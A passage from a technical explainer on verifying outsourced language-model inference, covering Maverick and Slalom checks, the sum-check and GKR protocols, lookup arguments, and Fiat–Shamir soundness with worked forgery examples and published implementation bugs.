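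The network limits the speed more than the checking does. One verification takes 8.5 milliseconds on the laptop, but the server sends about 13.8 MB for every token of Qwen3-32B, which takes 0.12 seconds. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the same data would take more than a second. The desktop halves the traffic by computing 71 of the matrix products itself. Llama 4 needs less data per token than the smaller Qwen3-32B because it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token.

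Long prompts are even slower for the laptop, because the server must send the outputs for every prompt token before the reply can begin. For a thousand-token prompt to Qwen3-32B, these outputs total roughly 13 GB and take close to two minutes to send. Even so, the first token arrived in about half the time it took when the laptop ran the model alone. The desktop avoids the transfer for Qwen3-32B by processing the prompt on its own GPU.

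The results in the table also depend on the client choosing its challenges once, computing the weighted sums of the rows of Q, and secretly reusing them for all requests. The client could then delete the weights, which is why the laptop needs so little storage. This makes the method close to Slalom's, because a fixed sparse challenge combined with the code amounts to one fixed secret list r. The sparse challenge matters when the client wants to replace its secret, for example after catching the server cheating.

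On the desktop, new challenges for Qwen3-32B took about 1.5 seconds with *Maverick* and more than 7 seconds with ordinary random lists, which require reading all 32 GB of weights from disk. When the client changed its challenges after every request, *Maverick* handled short requests 1.5 to 3 times as fast as the ordinary lists. For longer requests the two methods were equally fast, because the client could prepare the next challenges while the current request was running. However, *Maverick* requires the client to keep Q on disk, which takes 256 GB for this model. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a method that needs only 179 MB on the client for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, but it relies on two servers that do not collude.

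*Maverick* can also hide the prompt. The client adds a random-looking mask x′ to each input x, has the server compute M(x + x′), and subtracts Mx′ from the result. Slalom prepared every mask with a full matrix product in advance. A later proposal, Slalom at the Carnival, avoided this work by mixing masks from a small public set, but Merbaum and colleagues found that the server could cancel out such masks and learn part of the input. They instead generate masks with a second code. The secrecy of these masks rests on a computational assumption, while the soundness of the check remains statistical. Only the client can remove the masks and compute the nonlinear steps, so the server must wait for the client after every product. This takes 257 round trips per token for Qwen3-32B. At 10 milliseconds each, they would add up to more than two and a half seconds per token, so this mode is practical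 only when the client and server are close together, for example in the same data center.

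## Interactive proofs for a whole computation

A *Maverick* client checks every matrix product separately, so the server has to send it the result of each one. In an interactive proof, the server doesn't send these intermediate results. The client starts from the claimed output and works back through the computation by asking random questions, each of which the server answers with a few numbers. The final check involves only the input and the weights, so the client can do it without help.

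The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced in 1990. According to Thaler, in *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic*, the SNARKs with the fastest known provers are based on it. SNARKs are short proofs that need no back-and-forth.

### The sum-check protocol

Suppose g is a polynomial in n variables over a finite field F, with degree at most d in each variable. The server claims that H is the sum of g's values over all 2^n ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The client and server then do the following:

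1. The server sends a polynomial h₁(X) in one variable. If the server is honest, h₁(X) is the sum of g(X, x₂, …, xₙ) over all 0/1 values of x₂, …, xₙ.
2. The client checks that h₁ has degree at most d and that h₁(0) + h₁(1) = H. If not, it aborts.
3. The client picks a random challenge r₁ from F and sends it to the server. The server now has to show that g(r₁, x₂, …, xₙ) sums to h₁(r₁).
4. They repeat these steps for x₂, x₃ and so on. After n rounds every variable has a random value, and the remaining claim is that g(r₁, …, rₙ) = hₙ(rₙ). The client computes g at this point and accepts if the two sides are equal.

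For n = 20 and d = 2, computing the sum directly takes about a million evaluations of g. With sum-check, the client evaluates g once and receives 20 polynomials with three coefficients each, or 60 numbers. Each challenge halves the number of terms left in the sum, so in many applications the server's total work is proportional to the original number of terms.

An honest server always passes. To bound the soundness error, suppose that H is wrong, and let s₁ be the polynomial an honest server would send in the first round. Then s₁(0) + s₁(1) is the true sum, while h₁(0) + h₁(1) must equal H, so h₁ and s₁ differ. Both have degree at most d, so they agree at no more than d points, and the client's random point r₁ is one of these with probability at most d/|F|. Otherwise, h₁(r₁) is not the true sum of g(r₁, x₂, …, xₙ), and the server enters the second round with another false claim.

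The same argument applies in every round. A server that starts with a wrong sum and never gets lucky ends up with a false value for g(r₁, …, rₙ), which the client detects by computing the true one. The client therefore accepts a wrong sum only if the server gets lucky in at least one of the n rounds, which happens with probability at most nd/|F|. This bound holds even if the server has unlimited computing power.

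The client must check the degree of the polynomial the server sends. Over a field with 101 elements, a polynomial of degree up to 100 can take any values at all 101 points. Without the degree check, a server could send a polynomial that differs from the correct one only at 0, and the client's check at a random point would miss the difference with probability 100/101.

### A server that claims 28

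This example again uses the integers modulo 101, with g(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁x₂ + 2x₁ + 5. The values of g at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 5, 5, 7 and 10, which add up to 27, but the server claims the sum is 28.

An honest server would first send g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 7X + 10. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 17, which add up to 27. The cheating server needs a total of 28, so it sends 8X + 10 instead, whose values are 10 and 18. The two polynomials agree only at X = 0.

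Suppose the client's challenge is 5, where the server's polynomial gives 50 and the honest one gives 45. The server now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 50, although the true sum is 45. The honest second message, g(5, X) = 15X + 15, would fail the client's check, so the server has to send another false polynomial, such as 20X + 15, whose values at 0 and 1 are 15 and 35. This polynomial agrees with the honest one only at X = 0.

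If the second challenge is 3, the server's polynomial gives 75. The client computes g(5, 3) = 45 + 10 + 5 = 60 and aborts.

The server would have succeeded if the first challenge had been 0, because both polynomials equal 10 there. It could have answered honestly from then on, and the client would have accepted 28. Otherwise it had one more chance in the second round. The total error is at most 1/101 + 1/101 = 2/101, or 202 in 10,201. The best cheating strategy succeeds for 201 of the 10,201 pairs of challenges.

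### If the server learns a challenge early

Now suppose the server knows before its first message that the first challenge will be 5. It looks for a polynomial aX + b that passes the client's check and also gives the true value, 45, at 5:

a + 2b = 28 and 5a + b = 45.

Modulo 101, the solution is a = 63 and b = 33. The polynomial 63X + 33 equals 33 at 0 and 96 at 1, and these add up to 129, or 28 modulo 101. At 5 it equals 348, or 45 modulo 101. The server's next claim is therefore true, so it can answer honestly from then on, and the client is certain to accept 28.

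Knowing only the second challenge is also enough. In the run above, the server could have sent 14X + 18 as its second message. Its values at 0 and 1 are 18 and 32, which add up to 50, and its value at 3 is 60, which matches the client's final calculation.

The challenges don't have to stay secret after the server has sent the message they test. This is an advantage over Slalom, where a server that learned the client's random list could cheat on every later request. But the client must wait for each message before revealing the next challenge, so the protocol takes many round trips. The Fiat–Shamir transform, covered in the next section, avoids these round trips by computing the challenges from a hash of the earlier messages.

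### Turning a list into a polynomial

A neural network produces lists of numbers, while sum-check works on polynomials. The multilinear extension connects them. Take a list v of 2^n numbers and label each position with n bits. The multilinear extension of v is the polynomial V in n variables that has degree at most 1 in each variable and equals v(x) at every label x. At any other point r = (r₁, …, rₙ), its value is

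V(r) = Σ v(x)·e(r, x), where e(r, x) is the product of rⱼxⱼ + (1 − rⱼ)(1 − xⱼ) over all j,

and the sum runs over all labels x. If r is itself a label, e(r, x) is 1 for x = r and 0 for every other x, so the formula returns the list entry.

The polynomial 3x₁x₂ + 2x₁ + 5 from the example is the multilinear extension of the list (5, 5, 7, 10). At the point (5, 3), the four weights e(r, x) are 8, −12, −10 and 15, so the polynomial's value is 8·5 − 12·5 − 10·7 + 15·10 = 60, as before.

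Each list has only one multilinear extension. If it had two, their difference would be a nonzero multilinear polynomial that is zero at every label. But suppose we choose a term of the difference with the fewest variables, and set those variables to 1 and all others to 0. Every other term contains a variable set to 0, so the difference at this label equals the chosen term's coefficient, which isn't zero.

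By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, the extensions of two different lists agree at a random point with probability at most n/|F|. A client can therefore replace the claim "this layer's million outputs are correct" with a claim about the value of one polynomial at one random point.

### Working back from the output to the input

Sum-check ends with the client evaluating g. In a network, the sum for one layer contains values from the previous layer, which the client doesn't have. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, has the server supply the missing value and then prove it with another sum-check on the previous layer.

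The protocol represents a computation as a layered circuit of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. The output is at layer 0 and the input is at layer D, and each gate in layer i takes its two numbers from layer i + 1.

MIT's lecture notes *GKR Protocol* (2026) start with a much simpler method. The client asks for the two numbers that went into the output gate and checks that they give the claimed output. If they do but the output is false, at least one of the two numbers is also false. The client guesses which one, asks for the numbers that went into the gate that produced it, and continues down to the input. It is sure to catch a lie only if it guesses correctly at every layer, so for a circuit with D layers the guaranteed chance of catching one is 2^-D, or about one in a million for 20 layers.

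GKR also moves down one layer at a time, but each claim concerns a whole layer. Suppose every layer has 2^k gates, and let Vᵢ be the multilinear extension of the list of gate values at layer i. Let add(z, b, c) be 1 if gate z adds the values of gates b and c from the next layer, and 0 otherwise, and define mult(z, b, c) in the same way for multiplication. After extending these two functions to polynomials, we get

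Vᵢ(z) = Σ [add(z, b, c)·(Vᵢ₊₁(b) + Vᵢ₊₁(c)) + mult(z, b, c)·Vᵢ₊₁(b)·Vᵢ₊₁(c)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels b and c. When z is a label, this just means that each gate does its job. Both sides have degree at most 1 in each variable of z, so the equation also holds at every other point.

The client begins by working out the multilinear extension of the claimed outputs at a random point. For each layer, it then has a claim of the form Vᵢ(z) = v and does the following:

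1. It runs sum-check with the server on the sum above, which has 2k variables of degree at most 2. At the end, it needs to know the expression in brackets at a random pair of points b and c.
2. It computes add and mult at this point from its description of the circuit. The server supplies Vᵢ₊₁(b) and Vᵢ₊₁(c), and the client checks that the expression comes out right.
3. It combines the two new claims into one. The server sends a polynomial q of degree at most k, which should give the values of Vᵢ₊₁ along the straight line through b and c. The client checks that q has the two values the server has just supplied, picks a random point on the line, and takes q's value there as the claim for the next layer.

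Without the last step, the number of claims would double at every layer. At the bottom layer, V_D is the multilinear extension of the input, so the client can compute it.

The errors add up to at most (5Dk + k)/|F|. The random point for the outputs contributes at most k/|F|. In each layer, sum-check contributes at most 2k·2/|F|, and combining the claims contributes at most k/|F| because q has degree at most k. *A hybrid architecture for interactive verifiable computation*, by Vu, Setty and colleagues, gives 7Dk/|F| for a version that sums over three labels instead of two and starts from a single output.

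For 20 layers of 65,536 gates (k = 16) and the prime 2^61 − 1, the first bound is below one in a quadrillion. The server sends 113 numbers per layer, or about 18 kB in total. With a 31-bit field, the bound for the same circuit rises to about one in 1.3 million. Systems that use small fields for speed therefore draw their challenges from an extension field, a larger field that contains the small one as the complex numbers contain the real numbers. Thaler describes how the server can still do most of its multiplications in the small field.

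Interactive proofs before GKR covered harder problems, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even when scaled down to easy problems, they required more than polynomial work from the honest prover. GKR made the prover's work polynomial, and later refinements brought it close to the work of running the circuit. Apart from reading the input and output, the client's work grows with the depth of the circuit but only with the logarithm of its size.

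The client must be able to compute add and mult at a random point without going through every gate, so the wiring needs a short description. Vu and colleagues found this restriction severe for general programs. Neural networks are better suited because they already consist of layers and because the wiring of a matrix product follows a simple pattern.

### A small network

Let a network multiply its input (2, 1) by the weight matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and then square each result. The product is (4, 10) and the output is (16, 100). All numbers are again modulo 101. With one bit for each row or column, the multilinear extensions are

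- A(j) = 2 − j for the input,
- W(i, j) = 1 + 2i + j for the weights,
- Z(i) = 4 + 6i for the product,
- Y(i) = 16 + 84i for the output.

Giving each step of the network its own formula is more efficient than writing the network as separate gates. The server sends the output (16, 100), and the client picks a random point, say 3, and computes Y(3) = 268, which is 66 modulo 101.

For the squaring step, the formula is Y(3) = e(3, 0)·Z(0)² + e(3, 1)·Z(1)², which is −2·16 + 3·100. The server expands (5X − 2)(6X + 4)² and sends the resulting polynomial. The client checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 66 and picks the challenge 2, where the polynomial equals 2,048, or 28. The server states that Z(2) = 16, and the client confirms that e(3, 2)·16² is also 28.

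For the matrix product, the formula is Z(2) = W(2, 0)·A(0) + W(2, 1)·A(1) = 5·2 + 6·1. The server sends the polynomial (X + 5)(2 − X), whose values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 6, which add up to 16. If the client's challenge is 4, the polynomial gives −18. The client computes W(2, 4) = 9 from the weights and A(4) = −2 from the input, finds that their product is −18, and accepts without having seen the intermediate list (4, 10).

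Suppose the server instead saves computation by using a cruder weight matrix in which the 4 is a 3. It gets the product (4, 9) and the output (16, 81), then follows the protocol correctly with these values. Each sum adds up correctly until the last step, where the server's polynomial, (5 − X)(2 − X), equals −2 at the challenge 4. The client gets −18 using the correct weights and aborts because the two values differ.

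The first random point contributes at most 1/101 to the soundness error. The squaring step contributes 3/101, because its polynomial has degree 3, and the matrix product contributes 2/101. The total of 6/101 is far too high for real use, but with the prime 2^61 − 1 it would be 6 in about 2.3 quintillion.

At this size, the proof takes more work than running the network. But to check the product of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, sum-check requires the server to send only 36 numbers over 12 rounds, while Freivalds' check requires it to send all 16.8 million entries of the product. The server's extra work in sum-check grows only with the number of matrix entries.

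The client still has to compute W at a random point, which requires a pass over all the weights. For a single input vector, this is about as much work as multiplying by the matrix. Freivalds' check has the same problem when a model generates text. The client can spread the work over a batch of inputs, or the server can commit to the weights and prove the value of W at that point.

### ReLU, softmax and lookup tables

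Few real networks square their values. The usual nonlinear step in image networks is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and sum-check cannot handle it directly. Modulo 101, let the field elements stand for the numbers from −50 to 50. If a polynomial R(X) equals ReLU at all of them, then R(X) − X is zero at the 51 points from 0 to 50 but not at the negative ones, so R has degree at least 51. For the prime 2^61 − 1, the degree would be above 10^18. Such a polynomial is too large for the server to send, and the bound d/|F| would be above one half. Even a polynomial that matches ReLU only on 8-bit inputs, from −128 to 127, needs a degree of at least 128.

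Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. Language models use it in every attention layer to set the weight given to each earlier token. Finite fields have no counterpart to the exponential of a real number, and division in a field gives an exact result instead of a rounded one. Rounding is also a problem because whole numbers grow with every multiplication, so the network has to drop their last digits periodically, and no low-degree polynomial does that.

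An older remedy is to have the server supply every value in binary. The client can use the equation b(1 − b) = 0 to check that a number b is a bit, and the sign bit then determines what ReLU should return. This works, but the proof must then cover dozens of bits for each value.

A lookup argument replaces the calculation with a table that lists every allowed input with its output. For ReLU on the integers from −2 to 2, the table contains the pairs (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The server supplies an input and an output for each ReLU in the network and proves that every pair is in the table.

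To do this for all pairs at once, the client first picks a random β and turns each pair (z, y) into the single number z + βy. Call the resulting numbers a₁, …, a_N for the network's N pairs and t₁, …, t_T for the table. The server states how many times mⱼ the network uses each table entry. The client picks a random α, and the server proves that

1/(α − a₁) + … + 1/(α − a_N) = m₁/(α − t₁) + … + m_T/(α − t_T).

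With β = 10, the table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22. If the network uses (2, 2) twice and (−1, 0) once, both sides equal 2/(α − 22) + 1/(α + 1). If the server replaces (−1, 0) with the false pair (−1, 1), the left side contains 1/(α − 9), which the right side cannot contain because 9 is not in the table. Multiplying out the fractions then gives two different polynomials of degree less than N + T, which agree at a random α with probability at most roughly (N + T)/|F|. For a million lookups in a table of 65,536 entries, with the prime 2^61 − 1, this bound is about one in two trillion. There is also a small chance that β turns a false pair into the same number as a true one.

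The server can prove the two sums with GKR by treating the additions of fractions as a circuit. This combination dates from 2023. The equation comes from LogUp, published in 2022, and the first lookup argument of this kind, Plookup, appeared in 2020.

In LogUp, the number of lookups in one equation must stay below the prime. Otherwise, a server can repeat a false pair until its contribution cancels. Modulo 101, for example, using the same false pair 101 times adds 101/(α − 9) to the left side, which is zero, so the equation still holds. *Sable* uses a 31-bit prime and needs some 700 billion lookups for a long text, so it splits them into groups of at most 2^30.

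A lookup table for every 32-bit number would have more than four billion entries, so designers split each number into two 16-bit halves and look up each half in a table of 65,536 entries. A softmax needs several lookups. The server looks up the exponentials, and for each division it supplies a quotient and a remainder. It must then prove to the client that the quotient times the divisor plus the remainder equals the number being divided, and use another lookup to prove that the remainder is smaller than the divisor.

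Lookups also weaken the guarantee. In plain GKR, the circuit determines every intermediate value, but with lookups the server supplies the ReLU outputs, quotients and counts, and it must fix them before it learns α and β. Sending them all to the client would add back the traffic that the proof was meant to avoid, so the server usually sends a commitment instead, such as the root of a Merkle tree. The result is an argument, which is sound only against servers that cannot break the commitment.

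### SafetyNets and zkCNN

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) applied these methods to neural networks before practical lookup arguments existed. To suit the proof, it replaced ReLU with squaring and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region of an image, with a sum over the region. Only the last layer used softmax. The server sent the input scores for that layer's softmax, and the client computed the softmax itself.

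A network with two convolutional layers misclassified 0.63% of the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST set, and one with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons misclassified 25.7% of the speech sounds in the TIMIT set. Both networks used squaring as their activation function and did about as well as versions with ReLU.

For the speech network, checking a batch of 256 to 2,048 inputs took the client 8 to 82 times less time than running the network. The speedup depends on the batch size because the client has to go through all the weights once per batch. Producing the proof added about 5% to the server's running time, and the two sides exchanged less than 8 kB for the largest batch, not counting the inputs and outputs. The soundness error was below 2^-30. If the server returns a wrong output for one input in a batch, the client rejects the results for the whole batch.

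Squaring limits how deep such a network can be. Ghodsi and colleagues multiplied the weights and inputs by a constant and rounded to get whole numbers. Larger constants lose less accuracy, but each squaring roughly doubles the number of digits in a value, and nothing in the network scales the values down again. On a harder set of digit images, constants of 64 led to values of about 5.6 × 10^21, too large for the prime 2^61 − 1. The networks for the standard digit images and for speech needed the prime 2^127 − 1, which makes every operation slower. The client also had to know the weights, and the server saw every input.

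*zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) removed several of these restrictions. Its proofs cover ReLU and max pooling, and they are zero-knowledge, so a model's owner can prove that a prediction came from the model while keeping the model secret. Most of the work in an image network goes into convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. Liu and colleagues designed a sum-check for convolutions in which the server's extra work grows more slowly than the work of computing the convolution.

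Liu and colleagues tested their system on a version of VGG16 with 15 million parameters, much smaller than the one Slalom ran. Proving one prediction took 88.3 seconds, 1,264 times faster than earlier methods. The proof was 341 kB long, and the client checked it in 59.3 milliseconds. The system could also prove the secret model's accuracy on a public set of 20 images. *SafetyNets* had an overhead of 5%, and 88.3 seconds is a long time for a single image, but Liu and colleagues were proving a deeper, unmodified type of network while hiding its weights.

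Language models are far larger than the network in the *zkCNN* test. Qwen3-32B has about two thousand times as many parameters, and it runs once for every token it generates.

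## Proofs without interaction and the assumptions they add

In an interactive proof, each challenge requires a round trip, and a large proof needs many challenges. *Sable* uses about 510,000 challenges to prove a text of 4,096 tokens. At 10 milliseconds each, the round trips alone would take 85 minutes.

A recording of the exchange also can't convince anyone else. A server that knows the challenges in advance can make a false sum pass the check, and an outsider can't rule out that the client and server agreed on them beforehand. A customer who wants a refund, or an auditor who checks last month's answers, needs evidence that doesn't depend on who chose the challenges. It is therefore better for a deployed service to attach a single message to its answer that anyone can check later.

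### The Fiat–Shamir transform

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published the standard method for removing interaction in 1986. The server computes each challenge by hashing the transcript, which is everything the two sides would have exchanged up to that point. It then sends all its messages at once. The client recomputes the hashes and makes the same checks as in the interactive proof. Changing any earlier message changes the challenge unpredictably, so the server can't compute a challenge before fixing the message it tests.

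For example, the server that claimed a sum of 28 would hash the polynomial g, the number 28 and its first message, 8X + 10, and reduce the result modulo 101 to get the first challenge. To get the second, it would hash all of this again together with its second message.

The method works for public-coin protocols, in which the client sends only random numbers and keeps no secrets. These include sum-check and GKR but not Slalom, because its client reuses a secret list.

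### What the hash must cover

Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov write in *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* that the hash should cover the public parameters, the public input and every message so far. The hash should also cover the claimed output, since it is part of the statement. *Sable* hashes the statement first, including the commitment to the weights, a digest of the model's other constants, and hashes of the prompt and the reply. It also puts each message's length in front of it, because otherwise "12" followed by "3" would give the same hash as "1" followed by "23".

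The weak Fiat–Shamir transform leaves some or all of the public input out of the hash. The small network from the previous section shows why it fails. The correct output was (16, 100), and the client began by evaluating its multilinear extension at the random point 3, where it equals 66 modulo 101. If the server's hashes don't cover the output, the server can run the network honestly, learn that the point is 3, and look for another list with the same value there. The list (19, 1) works, since −2·19 + 3·1 = −35, which is also 66 modulo 101. The server sends (19, 1) with the honest proof, and the client accepts the wrong output because all the later steps concern only the value 66.

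Leaving a value that the server supplies along the way out of the hashes can be just as bad. Many sum-check systems save space by omitting one coefficient from each message, which the client can work out from the claimed sum. Take g = 3x₁x₂ + 2x₁ + 5 again, whose true sum is 27, and suppose the hashes don't cover the claimed sum H. The server sends only the constant term of each polynomial and picks 0 both times. If the hashes give the challenges 5 and 3, the client reconstructs the first polynomial as HX, which equals 5H at 5, and the second as 5HX, which equals 15H at 3. The final check requires 15H = g(5, 3) = 60, so the server claims that the sum is 4, and the client accepts.

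*Unfaithful Claims* (2026), by the security company OtterSec, reports gaps of this kind in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. In Expander and Binius64 the hash didn't cover the public input, and in Jolt it didn't cover claimed sums like H. To forge a proof, an attacker only had to solve a few equations. OtterSec challenged readers to use the bugs to prove a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The developers fixed all six systems between October 2025 and March 2026, with one or two lines of code each.

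Tests with an honest server can't reveal these gaps, and tests with randomly altered proofs rarely do, because a forgery needs exactly the right values. OtterSec partly blames research papers, which usually describe the interactive protocol and leave programmers to decide what to hash.

Similar mistakes have appeared for years. Trail of Bits named them "Frozen Heart" in 2022. In 2023, an audit found that a verifier for the blockchain network Linea hashed the statement but left two of the server's messages out of the last challenge. Ciobotaru and colleagues show that this omission alone is enough to forge a proof for any input. Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) describes a bug that would have let an attacker create unlimited amounts of certain confidential tokens. zkSecurity traced it to a single missing value. The foundation knows of no exploit, but the network disabled the whole proof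 program.

Some software libraries automatically hash everything the server sends. The hash can still omit the statement, which usually reaches the verifier separately. Binius64 used a design of this type and still had its bug. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft internet specification, sets out how to encode messages for the hash and how to turn the hash output into challenges.

### Unlimited attempts in private

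Even with a flawless implementation, a cheating server can choose a first message, hash it to get the challenge, and try a different message if that challenge doesn't help it cheat. The client never learns about the failed attempts.

Modulo 101, this makes cheating easy. The server that claims 28 can choose among 101 first messages aX + b with a + 2b = 28. All but one of them agree with the honest polynomial at exactly one point, and for each of these there is a 1/101 chance that the challenge is that point. A server that tries them all succeeds about 63% of the time, and if none works, it can vary its second message in the same way. In the live protocol, the best strategy succeeded only about 2% of the time.

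If each attempt succeeds with probability at most ε, then at least one of Q attempts succeeds with probability at most Qε. To keep the overall error to at most 2^-40 against a server that can make 2^64 attempts, we need 2^64·ε ≤ 2^-40, so ε must be at most 2^-104.

Suppose an attempt takes one hash, and a machine computes ten billion hashes a second. Making 2^64 attempts would take that machine 58 years, but a thousand such machines would take three weeks. If ε were 2^-40, a single machine would forge a proof in under two minutes on average.

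A challenge from a field with 2^61 elements can't bring ε below 2^-61, so the prime 2^61 − 1, which was large enough for the live protocols, is too small here. *Sable* draws its challenges from extension fields with about 2^124 elements or more. It also adds computation to each attempt by requiring a proof of work before certain challenges, in which the server must search for a number whose hash with the transcript meets a rare condition. The harder of its two searches takes about a billion hashes. An honest server does this once, but a cheating server must repeat it for every attempt at that challenge. With this work included, *Sable* has an ε of 2^-103.4, just short of the target above. Proofs that cover only a random sample of the computation are easier to cheat, because a server could keep hashing until it gets a sample that doesn't include its error.

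In a live exchange, the server gets one attempt per request, however fast its computers are. The client sees every failed attempt and can stop using the server after the first one, so an ε of 2^-40 is easily small enough.

A client can recover part of this advantage by sending a fresh random number with its request and requiring the server to include that number in every hash. The server then can't start its attempts before the request arrives, and a deadline limits how long it can continue. In 100 seconds, a thousand of the machines above would manage about 2^50 attempts instead of 2^64. The deadline doesn't help a third party who sees the proof later and can't tell how long the server took.

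### Round-by-round soundness

In a protocol with several rounds, the ordinary soundness error can be far smaller than the ε that matters after the transform. Suppose a check lets a false claim pass with probability 2^-20, and the client requires six runs in a row, each beginning with a new message from the server. In a live exchange, a false claim passes all six with probability 2^-120. After the transform, the server can work on the first run alone until it gets a challenge that lets the false claim pass, which takes about a million hashes. It can then keep that part of the transcript and repeat the process for each remaining run, so the whole forgery takes about six million hashes.

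*The Measure-and-Reprogram Technique 2.0* (2020) uses such an attack to calculate how much a server can gain from a quantum computer. *MIRA* (2023), a digital signature scheme, lists a version with two challenges among its known attacks. The forger guesses each challenge separately, so the attempts needed for each are added rather than multiplied.

The transform therefore needs a stronger property called round-by-round soundness. There must be a rule that classifies every unfinished transcript as doomed or not doomed, with three conditions:

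- If the statement is false, the transcript is doomed at the start.
- Whatever the server sends next, the following challenge rescues a doomed transcript with probability at most ε.
- The client rejects every finished transcript that is still doomed.

Each hash then gives the server a chance of at most ε to leave the doomed state, so Q hashes give it a chance of at most Qε. In sum-check, a transcript is doomed as long as the server's current claim is false, and a random challenge turns a false claim into a true one with probability at most d/|F|. The bound ε is the largest error of any single round, not the total over all rounds.

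For the six runs above, ε is no better than 2^-20, and more runs don't improve it. The client could instead require the server to send the first messages of all six runs together and derive all six challenges from one hash. The server then couldn't keep a lucky challenge while changing the others, and each attempt to cheat would succeed with probability 2^-120.

Designers have to show, for each protocol, that it is secure after the Fiat-Shamir transform. Nethermind's *Fiat-Shamir security of FRI and related SNARKs part 1* announces such a result for FRI, a common test that committed data come from a low-degree polynomial. The company StarkWare independently reached the same conclusion.

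### From proof to argument

Interactive sum-check is a proof in the strict sense, but the Fiat–Shamir transform turns it into an argument, whose soundness depends on assumptions about what real servers can compute. The transform uses a hash function to fix the challenge for every possible message. Some messages therefore lead to challenges that let a false claim pass, and a server with unlimited computing power could search until it found one.

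Most analyses use the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a table of random values that everyone can query but nobody can predict. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the Fiat-Shamir transform is sound for certain protocols in this model. A real hash function is a short public program, and no general proof covers it. Nearly all current SNARK systems rely on the assumption that the result carries over to real hash functions, as Arnon and Yogev (2025) point out in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*.

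Merkle trees require collision resistance, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. In *Sable*, this assumption adds about Q²/2^256 to the error, where Q is the number of hashes computed. For Q = 2^64, the added error is roughly 2^-128, far below the 2^-40 target.

Other systems replace the Merkle tree with a commitment that needs a trusted setup. In the KZG scheme, which the Linea verifier used, someone picks a secret number, publishes its powers disguised as points on an elliptic curve, and must then destroy the number. Anyone who kept the number could make a commitment appear to contain false values. The client has to trust whoever ran the setup and assume that nobody can compute the number from the published points.

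Hash-based systems like *Sable* avoid the setup. Some of these systems have used conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes to justify their error bounds, but *Sable* uses proven bounds. Crites and Stewart disproved three of these conjectures in 2025, according to the summary *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*.

### The 2025 attack on GKR-based arguments

Researchers had known for two decades that the transform can fail with every real hash function, even for a protocol that is sound in the random oracle model, but most of their examples were protocols designed to fail. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked arguments that combine GKR with a commitment, a type already in practical use. For any hash function, they construct a circuit for which the client accepts a false output. The attack works without a programming error, even if the hash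 covers the whole transcript.

Security proofs in the random oracle model assume that the circuit can't query the oracle. But a real hash function is a small computation, so a circuit can contain it. Arnon and Yogev illustrate the problem with a toy protocol:

1. The server claims to know data w for which a circuit C outputs y. It commits to w.
2. The client sends a random challenge ρ.
3. The server reveals C and w. The client accepts if C outputs y, but also if C outputs a 0 followed by ρ.

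In a live exchange, the second way to pass is harmless because the server must fix C and w before it sees ρ. After the transform, ρ is a hash of the transcript. The server can then choose a circuit C that computes the commitment to w, hashes the transcript, and outputs a 0 followed by that hash. If y starts with a 1, this circuit never outputs y, yet the client always accepts.

GKR has a similar weakness at the random point where the client evaluates the claimed output. A circuit that computes this point can produce an output that differs from the claimed one but agrees with it at that point. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that for any circuit and any desired output, there is a second circuit that computes the same function and lets the server forge that output. A client therefore has to know which circuit the server used, not just what function it computes.

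Arnon and Yogev call the attack particularly alarming because deployed blockchain systems use such proofs. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, on the blog Schneier on Security, describes it as important for theory but still highly contrived, and predicts that no practical attacks will follow.

A year later, *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to variants of two other proof systems, Spartan and Aurora. The attack applies when a program generates the equations that the server has to prove it can satisfy. If the challenges depend on the program but not on the equations, a cheating server can prepare an accepting transcript and write a program that generates equations to fit it. Fenzi also proves that with a simple repair, making the first challenge a hash of the generated equations, the program gives the server no extra way to cheat.

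Arnon and Yogev propose making the challenges too hard for the circuit to compute. The server hashes the transcript to get a puzzle, solves it, and includes the solution in the hash that produces the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more computation than the whole circuit performs, but checking the solution is quick. The server can't supply the solution to the circuit as data, because it committed to the data before the puzzle existed. The security proof allows the circuit to query the random oracle, but it covers only three-message protocols, and GKR has many more messages. The proof also doesn't rule out attacks that exploit the structure of a particular hash function.

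The transform therefore still depends on an assumption when it is applied to GKR. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) leaves the transform out of its analysis and cites the 2025 attack.

The attack doesn't affect interactive GKR, where the client picks the challenges after the circuit is fixed. It also requires a specially designed circuit, which a server can't substitute if the client already knows the right one. A *Sable* client gets the commitment to the weights and the digest of the other constants from a public registry, and anyone can recompute both from the open model. A provider with secret weights has more freedom to tailor the computation, because the weights partly determine it.

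## Which output of a language model counts as correct

Completeness and soundness both compare what the client accepts with f(x), so f has to give exactly one output for each input. Most language-model servers don't compute such a function. A user can send the same prompt to an honest server twice and get two different replies, even with random sampling switched off. The client and server therefore have to agree on which replies count as correct before anyone can prove that a reply is correct.

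### Why an honest server gives different replies

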